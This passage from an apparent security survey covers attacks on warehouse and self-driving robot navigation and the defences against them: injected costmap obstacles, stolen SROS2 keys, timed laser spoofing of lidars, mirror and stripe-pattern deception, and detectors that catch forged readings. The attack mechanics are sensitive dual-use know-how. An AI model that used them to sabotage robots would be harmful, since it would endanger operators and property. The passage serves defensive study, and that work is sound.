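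A separate program could then rebuild the costmap from these records and compare it with the one the planner is using. Any occupied cell that appears only in the planner's copy has no legitimate source, so the comparison would expose malicious code that writes directly into the combined grid. The comparison has to run outside the planner, because code that can alter the planner's map could also alter a check in the same process. The records would also help with cleanup, since a false wall saved to the stored map or shared with other robots remains after the intruder has gone.

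Such records are reliable only if the programs that supply them are. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, calls permissions for topics "necessary but not sufficient". It points to proposals to cryptographically bind each program to its declared inputs and outputs and check them at startup. This would make it harder to add a map output to a camera program unnoticed, but a compromised map server could still publish a false map, because maps are its declared output.

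### Rules for how programs interact

*Risk Analysis and Policy Enforcement of Function Interactions in Robot Apps* (Xu, Zhang and Bao, 2021) describes RTron, an earlier defence for the first generation of ROS. RTron looks for risky interactions between programs, such as two programs publishing on the same topic. It then inserts a coordination node, a small program that applies a rule to the messages before passing them on. The rule might give one publisher priority or block an action under certain conditions.

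Xu and colleagues ran RTron on 110 simple robot applications and four complex ones, and it identified 198 risky interactions in the complex ones. A chain of ten coordination nodes added about 5 milliseconds of delay, which they compared with a limit of 100 milliseconds for self-driving software. The delay would hardly matter to a planner that runs once a second.

Xu and colleagues also tested two attacks on a real TurtleBot3. In the first, a malicious program repeatedly commanded the robot to turn right, crashing it in a corridor. RTron prevented this by giving priority to the navigation program. In the second, the program sent the robot to an area with poor wireless coverage, where it lost contact with the server that did part of its computing. A rule against destinations in that area blocked the attack. The researchers had uploaded both malicious packages to the public ROS platform and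 encountered no security checks. They included a trigger that kept the packages from harming other users.

Neither attack involved obstacles, and the priority rule would work badly for obstacle data. A robot can follow only one velocity command at a time, but obstacles reported by several sources can all be real. If the costmap always gave lidar data priority over camera data, it would omit every obstacle that only the camera could see.

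A blocking rule looks more promising. A coordination node could reject any new map while the robot is driving, since most sites rarely need to change the stored map mid-run. Timed injection through the static layer would then fail, but the robot would have to wait for genuine map updates.

### Checking the map against the scan

The lidar can contradict a false map entry even if it came from a program with valid permission. A beam that returns from a wall 8 m away has crossed 8 m of apparently empty space. If the map shows an occupied cell 5 m along that beam, the entry is suspect. More generally, a beam with measured range z contradicts a cell at distance r when

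z > r + m

where m is a margin for error. The margin matters because the robot never knows its position and heading exactly. At a distance of 6 m, an error of one degree in heading shifts the beam sideways by about 10 cm, or two cells. The check should therefore require contradictions from several beams over several scans.

Nav2's obstacle layer already clears cells that sensor beams cross, but only in its own layer. A false wall in the static layer stays on the combined map even when beams pass through it, because Nav2 keeps the higher cost when it combines the layers.

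In the earlier example, corridor A is 20 m long and corridor B is 24 m, the obstacle is injected 18 m along A, and the lidar sees a cell clearly from 6 m away. Without the check, a late injection makes the robot travel 60 m. With the check, the attack should fail. At ten scans a second, the robot can collect five scans that contradict the false obstacle in half a second, as long as the planner waits that long before acting on a map entry that no scan supports. Meanwhile, the local planner can slow the robot in case the obstacle is real.

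The adversary can respond by injecting the obstacle earlier, when the robot has travelled 11 m. The cell is then 7 m ahead, 1 m beyond the robot's view. The robot replans, goes back 11 m and takes B, travelling 11 + 11 + 24 = 46 m in total. The check never runs because the robot turns round before the cell comes into view.

The robot could instead continue to 12 m and look before rerouting:

| Robot's choice at 11 m | Total if the obstacle is false | Total if the obstacle is real |
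| --- | --- | --- |
| Turn back at once | 46 m | 46 m |
| Go on to 12 m and look | 20 m | 48 m |

Looking adds 2 m to the robot's path if the obstacle is real and saves 26 m if it is false. Looking is much less worthwhile when the adversary injects the obstacle early. If the robot is only 2 m into the corridor, turning back gives a total path of 28 m. Going on to look would save 8 m if the obstacle were false but add 20 m if it were real. An early injection is therefore harder to expose but also causes less delay.

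### Obstacles the lidar misses

A beam that crosses a marked cell doesn't prove that the floor there is safe. Laser light can pass through clean glass. A scanner that sweeps one horizontal plane misses a pallet fork below that plane and a table top above it. An operator may also close an empty zone, for example because the floor is wet. A robot that cleared every marked cell a beam crossed could drive into a glass door.

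The check should therefore only mark an entry as suspect, and a second rule should decide whether to remove it based on its recorded source. A glass wall can stay if it is in the surveyed map that the owner signed. If a depth camera detected a low object, that camera should check again, since the lidar can't confirm or rule out the object. An operator's closed zone can stay until it expires, as long as a named person signed it. The robot can remove a contradicted entry that has no such support, ideally after slowing down and confirming with a second sensor.

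An adversary can also imitate these exceptions. Someone who can create a closed zone can block an aisle with an entry that the robot won't check against the lidar. Very few accounts should therefore have permission to close zones, and the system should alert a second person whenever a new zone blocks a route in use.

### Attacks through trusted programs

An adversary who knows about these defences can place the obstacle out of view or compromise a program that already has permission. Permissions could have excluded the separate malicious node that Szvoren and colleagues used in simulation. But no restriction on messages would have stopped their attack on the Go1, because it ran inside the global planner, which needs access to the costmap.

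An attacker can achieve much the same result with stolen credentials. Sakib and colleagues modified the package that creates SROS2 credentials so that it secretly copied each new key to the attacker. The attacking vehicle could then join the protected network as a legitimate member. It published false camera detections 60 times a second, which overrode the genuine ones. The targeted car stopped too early when the false data placed a stop sign 0.6 m away, and failed to stop when the data placed a nearby sign 5 m away. Sakib and colleagues recommend signed software packages and checks that incoming data is physically plausible, but did not test either.

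The closest published trial to a test of ROS 2 security against false obstacles used stop signs. Apparently no published trial has tested permissions, source records, interaction rules or the scan check against obstacles injected into the map. *RIPA* (2026), a simulation study of attacks on robots controlled by language models, states that SROS2 authentication would block its false lidar messages, but its attacks targeted unsecured configurations. The case for the source records and the scan check therefore rests on reasoning, and a defender would have to test both on site.

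The scan check also fails if the adversary can alter the scan to match the false map. The attack in *Seeing is Not Believing* gives the adversary this access by changing messages before they reach the security layer. It requires changing only one setting on the robot's computer. On a robot arm, it succeeded in all 100 runs without SROS2 and all 100 with it. Four detectors that looked for implausible arm movements each missed between 87% and 100% of the forgeries.

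The paper proposes having a secure chip at the sensor sign and number each reading, so that software on the robot can neither alter a reading nor replay an old one. If the scan check ran on a separate computer and accepted only signed lidar readings, an intruder in the navigation software could no longer make the scan agree with a false map. However, the chip would still sign a reading that someone had falsified by firing a laser at the lidar.

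## Detecting obstacles forged at the sensors

To catch a forged obstacle, the defender has to find something in the readings that a real object would not cause, or compare them with readings from another sensor. Signing the lidar readings is not enough, because a signature proves which sensor produced a reading but not that an object reflected the light. Comparing the map with the scan doesn't help either, because the scan is false.

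Researchers have built several detectors of this kind, nearly all for self-driving cars. These cars carry 3D lidars, which fire beams at different heights to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. Small indoor robots often carry a 2D lidar, which sweeps a single horizontal plane. Apparently nobody has published a test of these detectors on a 2D lidar, so their detection rates don't apply directly to a warehouse robot that uses one.

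### How a timed pulse creates a false point

A lidar fires a short laser pulse and times the echo. If the echo arrives after a time Δt, the distance to the object is

d = c × Δt / 2

where c is the speed of light. The division by two accounts for the trip out and back, so an echo after 40 nanoseconds puts the object 6 m away. A basic lidar can't tell its own echo from another pulse of the same wavelength that arrives while it is listening.

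In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) forged lidar points using three components. A light sensor detects a pulse from the victim's lidar, a delay circuit waits for a chosen time, and an infrared laser then fires at the lidar during one of its next firing cycles. Their target, the Velodyne VLP-16, has 16 lasers that fire in a fixed order every 55 microseconds, so the adversary knows which laser's echo the lidar is waiting for at any moment and can choose both the direction and the distance of the false point. Each extra nanosecond of delay moves the point 15 cm farther away.

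The false points covered only 8° horizontally. Cao and colleagues fed them to Apollo, whose neural network decides which groups of lidar points are obstacles. They tried several patterns, including a wall, and the network classified none of them as an obstacle. They then searched for arrangements of points that would make the network detect an obstacle about 5 m ahead. A standard optimiser succeeded 30% of the time, and combining it with a broader search raised the rate to about 75%. In Apollo's simulator, the false obstacles made a moving car brake hard and kept another car waiting at a junction indefinitely.

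A robot that uses Nav2's obstacle layer lacks this accidental protection, because a single reading is enough to mark a cell as occupied. At 5 m, 8° spans about 70 cm. The small vehicle described earlier needs 48 cm of clear floor on either side of an occupied cell, so a false wall of that width would close even a fairly wide aisle. The simple patterns that failed against Apollo would probably reroute such a robot.

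Keeping the obstacle in place is harder. Once the adversary's laser stops, the next beam to cross the cell clears it. At ten scans a second, a point forged in one scan lasts about a tenth of a second, so a planner that runs once a second will usually miss it. To cause a long detour, the adversary has to maintain the obstacle until the robot can no longer see that spot. Suppose the robot turns round 12 m into a straight corridor and drives back at half a metre per second, with the false obstacle in view the whole way. The adversary has to forge it for 24 seconds, or 240 scans in a row.

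Zhang and colleagues conclude that it is still difficult to forge an object less than 5 m from a modern lidar, because nearby objects produce dense points that are hard to imitate. This protects cars from attacks that aim to cause hard braking, which usually require a close obstacle. Attacks that aim to reroute a robot can use a more distant obstacle, since a planner will avoid an aisle that appears blocked 10 m ahead.

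A defender can force the adversary to work at close range by lowering the maximum distance at which Nav2's obstacle layer accepts a reading as an obstacle. But the robot then registers real obstacles later. In the earlier example, the crate is 18 m along corridor A. A robot that detects it from 6 m away turns round at 12 m and travels 12 + 12 + 24 = 48 m. If the robot accepts obstacles only within 3 m, it turns round at 15 m and travels 15 + 15 + 24 = 54 m.

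### Occlusion and shadows

A solid object blocks light, so the space behind it should be empty in the scan. A forged object made of a few dozen points doesn't block light, so most beams aimed at it pass through and reflect off whatever is behind it.

CARLO, which Sun and colleagues introduced in 2020, checks whether a detected object blocks lidar beams as a real one would. An object detector first draws a three-dimensional box around each object it finds. CARLO then examines the wedge of space formed by the beams that pass through the box, and measures how much of it is open and how much is hidden from the lidar. If too many beams get through, the object is probably fake. Shadow-Catcher, by Hau and colleagues (2021), calculates where the object should cast a shadow and checks that region for points that a real object would have blocked.

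*Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) gives detection rates of 94.5% for CARLO and 94% for Shadow-Catcher. When Cho, Cao and colleagues later retested CARLO in *ADoPT* (2023), it caught between 48% and 54% of forged objects but also raised an alarm on 47% to 48% of ordinary scans. These rates are so close that a CARLO alarm is of very little use as evidence of an attack.

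Cho and colleagues blame the boxes, which often fit their objects poorly. A box that is too large includes beams that pass beside a real object, which makes the object look transparent. The researchers were comparing CARLO with their own detector, so a defender shouldn't treat their figures as final. But the gap is wide enough to justify testing CARLO on one's own robot before relying on the 94.5%.

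Attackers' lasers have also improved since researchers designed these checks. You and colleagues trace the progress from 10 forged points in 2017 to 200 in 2020. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) report in *D-SLAMSpoof* that attackers can now replace nearly all the points in an 80° field of view. An attacker who can do this could also remove the real points behind a forged object, which would give it a convincing shadow.

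An occlusion check has much less data to use with a 2D lidar. If the lidar takes one reading per degree, a box 50 cm wide at a distance of 5 m spans just under 6°, so the adversary needs only about six false points per scan. Each one replaces the real reading in that direction, and the lidar has no beams at other heights that could pass through the false box. The defender could instead look for flicker. If the adversary's laser misses in some scans, the wall behind the false box briefly reappears, which wouldn't happen with a real cardboard box. But chair legs and wire mesh also flicker, so this test would cause some false alarms.

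### Consistency with earlier scans

Real objects rarely appear suddenly, so a defense can look for forged ones by comparing each scan with earlier ones. You et al. built 3D-TC2 on this principle. It passes earlier scans to a neural network called MotionNet, which predicts what the current scene should look like from above and labels each patch of ground as a vehicle, bike, pedestrian, other object or background. An object detector separately draws boxes around the objects in the current scan. 3D-TC2 lays these boxes over the prediction and finds the most common label inside each one. If the object detector reports a car where MotionNet predicted mostly background, 3D-TC2 raises an alarm.

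You and colleagues tested 3D-TC2 on nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. They inserted a false object 5 to 8 m in front of the car in each of 362 scans and ran the test with each of two object detectors. 3D-TC2 caught 98% of false cars with both detectors. It caught 57% of false pedestrians and 95% of false cyclists with one detector, and 47% and 46% with the other. The researchers attribute the weaker results to MotionNet, which often misclassifies people and bicycles.

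ADoPT, the detector built by Cho and colleagues, works directly on points rather than boxes. It uses the last ten scans, which cover one second, to estimate how each point is moving. When the next scan arrives, it shifts the old points to their expected positions, combines them with the new points, and groups neighbouring points into clusters. A real object's cluster should contain both old and new points, so ADoPT discards every cluster that contains an old point. The remaining clusters contain only new points and may be forgeries.

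A forged object can also disrupt the motion estimate by pulling nearby real points towards it. ADoPT limits this by minimising

L = α × L_chamfer + β × L_coherence

The first term measures how far the shifted old points are from the nearest new points, and vice versa. The second penalises points in the same cluster that move in different directions. Cho and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 2, so that an object's points tend to move together.

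They compared the three detectors on nuScenes, using dense forgeries of up to 200 points and sparse ones of up to 64. The table gives the percentage of forged objects that each detector caught and the percentage of ordinary scans that set off a false alarm. The ranges for 3D-TC2 cover its results with the two object detectors.

| | CARLO | 3D-TC2 | ADoPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dense false car | 48.0% | 98.3–98.6% | 97.2% |
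| Dense false cyclist | 49.4% | 45.8–95.0% | 98.3% |
| Dense false pedestrian | 48.0% | 47.5–56.9% | 95.2% |
| False alarms, dense settings | 47.2% | 19.6–20.7% | 4.5% |
| Sparse false car | 54.4% | 53.5–84.2% | 85.4% |
| False alarms, sparse settings | 47.9% | 16.3–16.6% | 9.3% |

ADoPT did best overall, but its false alarm rate of 4.5% is high for a detector that checks every scan. At ten scans a second, it amounts to 27 false alarms a minute, so the robot can't treat every alarm as an attack. Cho and colleagues also tuned ADoPT separately for the two kinds of forgery, but a defender doesn't know in advance which kind the adversary will use. For dense forgeries, a cluster needed at least 17 closely spaced points, while for sparse ones it needed nine points up to three times as far apart.

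A more serious limitation is that the tests of 3D-TC2 and ADoPT used only objects forged in a single scan. If the adversary keeps forging the same object, its points soon become part of the history that the detector uses for comparison. By the second scan, ADoPT may find old points in the object's cluster and classify the cluster as genuine. An adversary has to keep forging an object to reroute a robot, and doing so could also help the attack escape detection.

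Cho and colleagues suggest deleting forged points as soon as ADoPT finds them, which would keep the history free of them. They did not test this, and the detector may be too slow. ADoPT took 2.1 seconds to check a scan on a server with a graphics card, and in that time the lidar produces 21 more scans, enough to fill the ten-scan history twice. A faster version took 0.7 seconds but kept only about 87% of the original accuracy.

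You and colleagues assumed an adversary who knows everything about the detector, but the attacks they tested did not use that knowledge. They left attacks over several scans for later work. Cho and colleagues did not design an attack against ADoPT either, so neither set of detection rates applies to an adversary who uses knowledge of the defence.

Such an adversary might attach the forged obstacle to a real object. Most of ADoPT's misses were false objects next to real ones, because their points merged into a single cluster. Cho and colleagues consider these misses fairly harmless, since a car has to avoid the real object anyway, but they matter much more in a narrow aisle. If a forgery extends a shelf by 45 cm into an aisle 90 cm wide, only 45 cm of floor appears clear, and a robot that needs 48 cm will turn back.

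Warehouses may also cause more false alarms than roads. Whenever the robot rounds the end of a rack, people and pallets that were hidden come into view. They don't appear in its earlier scans, so a detector that treats every new object as suspect would flag many of them.

### Consistency with the robot's own movement

Other detectors check whether objects move plausibly. PercepGuard checks whether an object's motion in the camera images fits its label, so it would flag a "person" that moves like a car. PhyScout (2024) looks for spoofed sensor data by checking consistency across space and time. Zhang and colleagues judge that consistency checks in general work best outdoors, where the surroundings offer many features to compare. A plain corridor offers few, and motion alone cannot distinguish a stationary forged box from a real one.

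But the robot itself is moving, which makes a stationary forgery harder to maintain. As the robot drives straight towards a real box at speed v, the measured distance r should shrink between scans according to

r(t + Δt) = r(t) − v × Δt

A robot that moves at half a metre per second and scans ten times a second gets 5 cm closer to a stationary obstacle with each scan. To imitate this, the adversary has to shorten the delay of the laser pulse by a third of a nanosecond between scans. With a constant delay, the false box would stay the same distance ahead of the robot and drift 50 cm across the map every second. The robot already measures its own speed, so checking for this drift would take little extra work. However, a person walking ahead at the robot's pace would also stay at a constant distance, and an adversary who can track the robot could adjust the delay.

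Keeping a laser aimed at a moving lidar is already practical. Nagata and colleagues used a device that follows the lidar with a camera and turns the laser with a motor. They used it to attack the robot's estimate of its own position instead of its obstacle detection. The device forges a wall that moves towards and away from the lidar, which misleads software that estimates the robot's movement by aligning successive scans.

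The attack worked indoors against a VLP-16 lidar and a motion sensor on a rig resembling a mobile robot. Nagata and colleagues processed each recording 100 times with different random settings. The position error reached 3 m in nearly every run for all three positioning programs they tested. A robot that misjudges its position by 3 m also puts real walls in the wrong place on its map, and one of them could appear to block an open aisle.

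As a defence, Nagata and colleagues compare the lidar's estimate with the movement measured by inertial sensors, which laser pulses can't affect. They combine the errors in direction and speed into one score:

D = w₁ × E_direction + w₂ × E_speed

If D exceeds a threshold, the robot ignores the lidar's position estimate and navigates by its inertial sensors until the attack ends. In simulation, 96% of alarms were correct, and the method caught 97% of the errors. But the simulated adversary did not try to keep D below the threshold, and a slower drift might have gone unnoticed. The method also can't detect a false obstacle that leaves the position estimate unchanged.

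### Lidars that resist false pulses

The attack by Cao and colleagues relied on the lidar's fixed firing schedule. Many newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses, mainly to avoid interference from other lidars. If the timing varies by up to 100 nanoseconds, a false point can land up to 15 m from where the adversary wanted it.

A costmap that accepts every reading would still mark these scattered points as obstacles. The defender could therefore mark a cell only after three scans in a row return a reading there. If false points in a given direction spread evenly over 15 m, or 300 cells of 5 cm, the chance that three in a row land in the same cell is about 1 in 90,000. A real box would be marked after three scans, in which time a robot at half a metre per second moves about 15 cm. Nobody appears to have tested this combination.

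Some lidars also fingerprint their pulses with a pattern that the receiver looks for in each echo. An adversary then has to copy the pattern as well as the timing. An adversary might get round both defences by capturing each pulse and sending it straight back, which requires no prediction. Petit and colleagues demonstrated an early version of this relay attack in 2015. The light has to reach the attacking device first, so the false points could appear only beyond the device. However, a device hidden at the start of an aisle could still forge an obstacle farther along it.

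Nagata and colleagues consider varied timing an effective defence against forged points and expect it to limit their own attack, but they tested only the VLP-16, which doesn't vary its timing. Zhang and colleagues are more cautious and point to recent attacks that undermine the protections in newer lidars. They also describe an attack that manipulates a lidar's readings with electromagnetic interference instead of laser light, so a defender who protects only the optics may still be vulnerable.

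Timing and fingerprints don't stop an adversary from jamming the lidar, which means flooding it with so many pulses that the readings become random. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to recover the real readings. A lidar normally records how the returning light varies over time, takes the strongest peak as the echo, and discards the rest. Under attack, the strongest peak is usually a false pulse, but the weaker real echo is often still in the recording.

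Yoshida and colleagues tell false pulses from real echoes by using the several lasers that many modern lidars fire at once. The adversary's beam is wide enough to reach all the receivers, so the same false pulses appear in every recording. Real echoes differ between recordings because each laser hits a different spot. A neural network called PULSAR-Net marks the pulses that look false, the software removes them, and the lidar then picks the strongest remaining peak as usual.

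Yoshida and colleagues trained PULSAR-Net only on simulated attacks, then tested it on a production-ready lidar with 96 simultaneous lasers. Jamming had hidden almost every vehicle. PULSAR-Net recovered 92% of them when the lidar was stationary and 73% when it was moving. Yoshida and colleagues randomly varied the pulse timing in the simulated attacks but did not report an attack designed to defeat the network.

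The study tested PULSAR-Net only against jamming, not on forged obstacles. Comparing recordings across receivers could in principle expose forged obstacles too, since a false pulse would also reach several receivers at once. But a lidar with one laser has no simultaneous recordings to compare. When Yoshida and colleagues simulated a one-laser lidar, the network recovered 68% to 73% of points, compared with 86% to 90% with five lasers. The network also needed a powerful desktop graphics card to process about 32 scans a second, and most commercial lidars don't give users the raw recordings. PULSAR-Net is therefore more likely to reach small robots through lidar manufacturers than as an add-on.

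### Mirrors and striped patterns

An adversary can deceive a lidar without sending any light. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used ordinary mirrors. When a pulse hits a mirror, it bounces to another object and returns by the same path. The lidar assumes that the pulse travelled in a straight line, so it reports a point behind the mirror at a distance of

d = d₁ + d₂

where d₁ is the distance from the lidar to the mirror and d₂ is the distance from the mirror to the other object. If the mirror is 3 m away and reflects a wall 2 m from it, the lidar reports a point 5 m away in the direction of the mirror.

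Yahia and colleagues tested this on a car running Autoware, using about $60 worth of mirror tiles. The false points built up over several scans in the car's occupancy grid, which works much like a costmap. Autoware identified the reflection as a vehicle with 65% confidence with four tiles and 74% with six. With six tiles at each of three angles, the car stopped for an obstacle that wasn't there. All the tests were run at about 8 km/h, closer to a delivery robot's speed than to normal driving.

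Timing changes and fingerprints don't detect false obstacles created with a mirror, because the lidar is receiving its own pulses. Checks over time may not help either, since a well-placed mirror produces a stable reflection for many scans. The attacker's main constraint is that the false obstacle always appears behind the mirror. A mirror flat against a corridor wall would put it inside or beyond the wall, where it blocks nothing. At a junction, however, a mirror on the corner could make the side aisle look blocked as the robot approaches.

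Mirrors can also hide real objects. In the same study, a mirror in front of a traffic cone removed the cone from the scan at every angle tested. A robot that learned to ignore reflections might still drive into an object behind a mirror unless it had another way to detect the object.

Yahia and colleagues tried only one of the defences they proposed, a thermal camera. It showed no object where the false vehicle appeared, but they reported only images, not detection or false alarm rates. The method seems better suited to cars than to warehouses. A real cardboard box at room temperature may look just like the floor to a thermal camera, so a robot that relied on the camera over the lidar could drive into it. Yahia and colleagues also suggested using the brightness and shape of each echo to identify mirrors, but they have not yet built such a detector.

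Stereo cameras have a different weakness. They estimate depth by finding the same point in two images taken side by side. The nearer the point, the farther it shifts between the images:

Z = f × B / s

Here Z is the distance to the point, f is the camera's focal length in pixels, B is the distance between the two lenses, and s is the shift in pixels. With a focal length of 700 pixels and lenses 12 cm apart, a wall 6 m away shifts by 14 pixels. If somebody covers the wall with stripes that repeat every 7 pixels, the software may match a stripe with its neighbour, measure a shift of 21 pixels, and place the wall 4 m away.

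The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that this problem affected several sensors, depth algorithms and AI models. In one test, researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and part of it appeared close enough to trigger a response such as braking. A small pattern can cause this error, and so can ordinary fences, without an adversary. The team developed software that recognises repeated patterns and avoids choosing the wrong match, and modified AI models to respond differently to such patterns. They tested these defences in simulation and on a real vehicle, but the announcement gives no detection rates.

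### Comparing several sensors

A laser aimed at a lidar usually leaves the camera and radar unaffected, so a robot can check whether its other sensors also detect an obstacle that the lidar reports. Self-driving cars commonly combine sensor data in this way, which is called sensor fusion. Zhang and colleagues found that researchers had evaluated only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation against systems that use fusion.

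Most published success rates may therefore overstate the danger to a car with several working sensors. It is unknown whether fusion would have stopped the other 55 attacks, because nobody had tested them against it. The survey is little reassurance to the owner of a robot that finds obstacles with a single lidar, since the robot has no fusion to defeat.

Some attacks can succeed despite sensor fusion. Zhang and colleagues describe one that uses a specially shaped object to hide from both the camera and the lidar. Another, by Hallyburton and colleagues, changes only the lidar data but chooses the location so that the lidar outweighs the camera in the combined result. Zhang and colleagues also suggest forging objects beside a road to exploit an overcautious planner. Forged boxes might then stop Apollo as real ones did in the roadside tests by Wan and colleagues, although nobody has demonstrated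 this.

The way a robot combines its sensors matters more than the number of sensors it has. Because Nav2 normally keeps the highest cost from any layer, adding a camera as another obstacle layer would not protect against a forged lidar reading. It could make the robot easier to attack, because an adversary could then add obstacles by spoofing either sensor.

The defender could instead require two sensors to agree before marking a cell as occupied, but this makes collisions more likely. Suppose each sensor independently misses 2% of real obstacles. If either one can mark a cell, the robot misses 0.04% of obstacles. If both must agree, it misses about 4%, or 100 times as many. Some misses are predictable, since a camera works poorly in the dark and a 2D lidar detects only what crosses its scanning plane.

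A compromise is to keep the obstacle on the map but record that only one sensor detected it. The local planner would still avoid the spot, while the global planner could wait for a closer look before taking a long detour. Yahia and colleagues propose something similar for cars: when sensors disagree, the system lowers its confidence in the detection or slows the car until later readings resolve the disagreement. They did not build or test this part of their defence. They also warn that sensors often disagree for harmless reasons, such as poor light.

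In a warehouse, the second sensor can be on another robot. A laser aimed at one robot's lidar won't produce the same false box in the scan of a robot at the other end of the aisle, unless the adversary attacks both robots and matches the two forgeries. Mirrors are also less convincing from a second viewpoint, because the reflection changes with the lidar's position. According to Zhang and colleagues, such checks depend on good communication and trust between the robots. A compromised robot could report an obstacle that doesn't exist or confirm one forged at another robot's sensors.

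The other robot also has to be able to see the disputed spot. If a rack blocks its view, its failure to detect a box is not evidence that the box is fake. A fleet that shares obstacles should therefore record which robots have scanned each location and what they found, instead of just adding every report to a common map. Otherwise, an adversary who deceives one robot could close the aisle to all of them.

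## Judging whether an obstacle is deliberate and choosing a response

A cardboard box left in an aisle to delay a robot passes every test for forged sensor readings, because the box is real. The only possible clues to intent are where it stands, when it appeared, and how often the robot meets others like it. Even if the defender correctly concludes that someone placed the box deliberately, the robot still needs a safe way to respond.

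### Judging an obstacle by its place and timing

Ordinary obstacles appear at places and times unrelated to the robot's route. An adversary picks a position that forces a long detour and, with timed injection, places the obstacle shortly before the robot arrives. For each new obstacle, a detector could therefore record how long ago a sensor last detected that patch of floor as clear, how close the robot was when the obstacle appeared, and where the position falls in the site's ranking by detour length.

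A single obstacle is weak evidence of intent because people routinely step in front of robots, but a run of obstacles in disruptive positions is stronger evidence. If 5% of ordinary obstacles land in the most disruptive 5% of positions by chance, the probability that three in a row do so is 0.05³ = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000. A robot that meets ten obstacles a day would encounter such a run by chance about once in 800 days. A fleet of 100 robots would encounter one about every eight days, so its operator would need a longer run or other evidence.

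The defender has to measure on site what share of ordinary obstacles fall in the most disruptive positions, rather than rely on the 5% figure. The attack by Szvoren and colleagues tended to place obstacles in narrow passages and corners, but staff may well leave carts there too. If the share is 20%, the chance of three in a row rises to 0.008, and one robot would raise a false alarm about every 12 days. The detector should count each object only once, because one forgotten pallet can block three trips.

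The side from which an obstacle approaches can also suggest that it is deliberate. The attacking robot in the simulations by Li and colleagues repeatedly approached its victim from one side. If ordinary encounters were equally likely on either side, the chance of eight in a row on the same side would be 1 in 128. Such a run would be much more common in a building where everyone keeps to the right.

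Apparently nobody has published a detector that judges obstacles by when they appear and how much their position disrupts the robot's path. Wan and colleagues suggest detecting the placement patterns of roadside objects, but leave this for future work. The closest published method seems to be in *Securing Autonomous Service Robots through Fuzzing, Detection, and Mitigation* (2020), which addresses false distance readings that imitate a moving obstacle and can steer a robot into a wall. The robot records the obstacles it has met at each place and checks new readings against that record. If it can no longer trust the distance sensor, it navigates by the record alone. This could help against forged readings, but the robot could drive into a newly placed box because the box is not in the record.

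An adversary who knows about a placement detector can evade it by avoiding the 5% of positions that add the most distance to the trip. How much this limits the harm depends on the building. In the 20 m corridor A from the earlier example, an obstacle injected just ahead of the robot at y metres adds 2y + 4 metres. The worst 5% is the last metre, where the detour is 42 to 44 m, so an adversary who stays just short of it gives up only about 2 m. But in a building where a few bottlenecks add 40 m each and no other position adds more than 6 m, avoiding the bottlenecks reduces the harm by 85%.

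The defender can do better by looking at all obstacle positions instead of only the top 5%. If ordinary obstacles fall evenly along corridor A, discovering one late adds an average of 24 m to the trip. An adversary whose obstacles add much more than that will eventually stand out, so staying hidden over many trips requires keeping the average to about 24 m, a little over half the maximum. The adversary could still use more obstacles, so the detector should also track how many appear. An adversary who needs to strike only once doesn't face this limit, because one obstacle doesn't form a pattern.

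### Checking the robot's own motion

Another kind of detector checks whether the robot is moving as commanded. Guo, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots*, built an early one called RIDS (robot intrusion detection system). It uses two equations:

x_k = f(x_{k−1}, u_{k−1}) + motion noise

z_k = h(x_k) + sensor noise

Here x_k is the robot's position and heading at step k, u_{k−1} is the last command, and z_k is the set of sensor readings. The function f predicts where the command should take the robot, and h predicts what the sensors should read there. Suppose the robot receives a command to move 10 cm. If the wheel sensors measure 10 cm but the lidar's position estimate jumps by 30 cm, something has probably corrupted the lidar data. If all the sensors indicate 30 cm, the fault is more likely in the motors or their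 commands.

The prediction gives RIDS an advantage over a majority vote among sensors, which fails when an adversary corrupts two out of three in the same way. RIDS compares several hypotheses about which sensors are clean and accepts the most likely one. In 20 experiments on a small wheeled Khepera robot, its rates of false alarms and missed attacks both averaged below 1%, and it detected attacks within 0.4 seconds on average. It needed at least one of the robot's three sensors to be clean.

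RIDS would still miss most obstacle attacks. When a false wall appears on the map, the planner commands a turn, the robot turns, and every sensor's readings match the predicted motion. Driving around a real box produces the same match. A forged obstacle could trigger an alarm only if the false lidar points also disturbed the robot's position estimate.

Some attacks on motion cannot be detected, even in principle, from the data the controller receives. *Perfectly Undetectable Reflection and Scaling False Data Injection Attacks via Affine Transformation* (Ueda and Kwon, 2024) studies a two-wheeled robot that receives commands over a network and reports its position back. The adversary alters both the commands and the position reports. For the attack to be perfectly undetectable, the altered position must match the true one at the start and then change exactly as the position of a robot that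 is not under attack would under the controller's commands.

Two simple alterations meet both conditions. In a reflection attack, the adversary reverses every turning command and mirrors the reported position. If the controller sends the robot 10 m forward and 5 m to the left, the robot ends up 5 m to the right instead, but the controller receives a position 5 m to the left. In a scaling attack, the adversary might halve the speed commands and double the reported distances from the starting point. The adversary doesn't need to know how the controller works, because the controller receives the same data as in a normal run. Ueda and Kwon showed that the attacks were feasible on a TurtleBot 3.

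An adversary with this much control can divert a robot without any obstacle. But the result applies to a controller that receives only position and heading. If the controller also received lidar scans, they would show walls on the wrong side of a reflected route, so the adversary would have to forge the scans too. A robot that plans and steers on board doesn't send these messages over a network. As a countermeasure, Ueda and Kwon propose monitoring a signature, a value calculated from the robot's state with a function that an adversary would find hard to work out, but they don't consider this permanently secure.

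### Recovering from false sensor readings

After an alarm, the robot still has to keep moving safely. Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks*, built a recovery system called DeLorean for drones and ground rovers. While all is well, it saves the vehicle's recent positions, speeds and orientations in windows of 15 to 18.5 seconds. When a separate detector raises an alarm, DeLorean looks for quantities that have changed abruptly. Its threshold for each one is

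δ = median(e) + 3 × standard deviation(e)

where e is the change between successive measurements on attack-free trips. If a quantity exceeds its threshold twice in a row, DeLorean disconnects the sensor responsible. It then estimates the missing values from the saved history and the vehicle's physics, while the other sensors continue to work as usual. In the researchers' tests, 93% of missions under attack ended within 10 m of the destination without a crash or stall.

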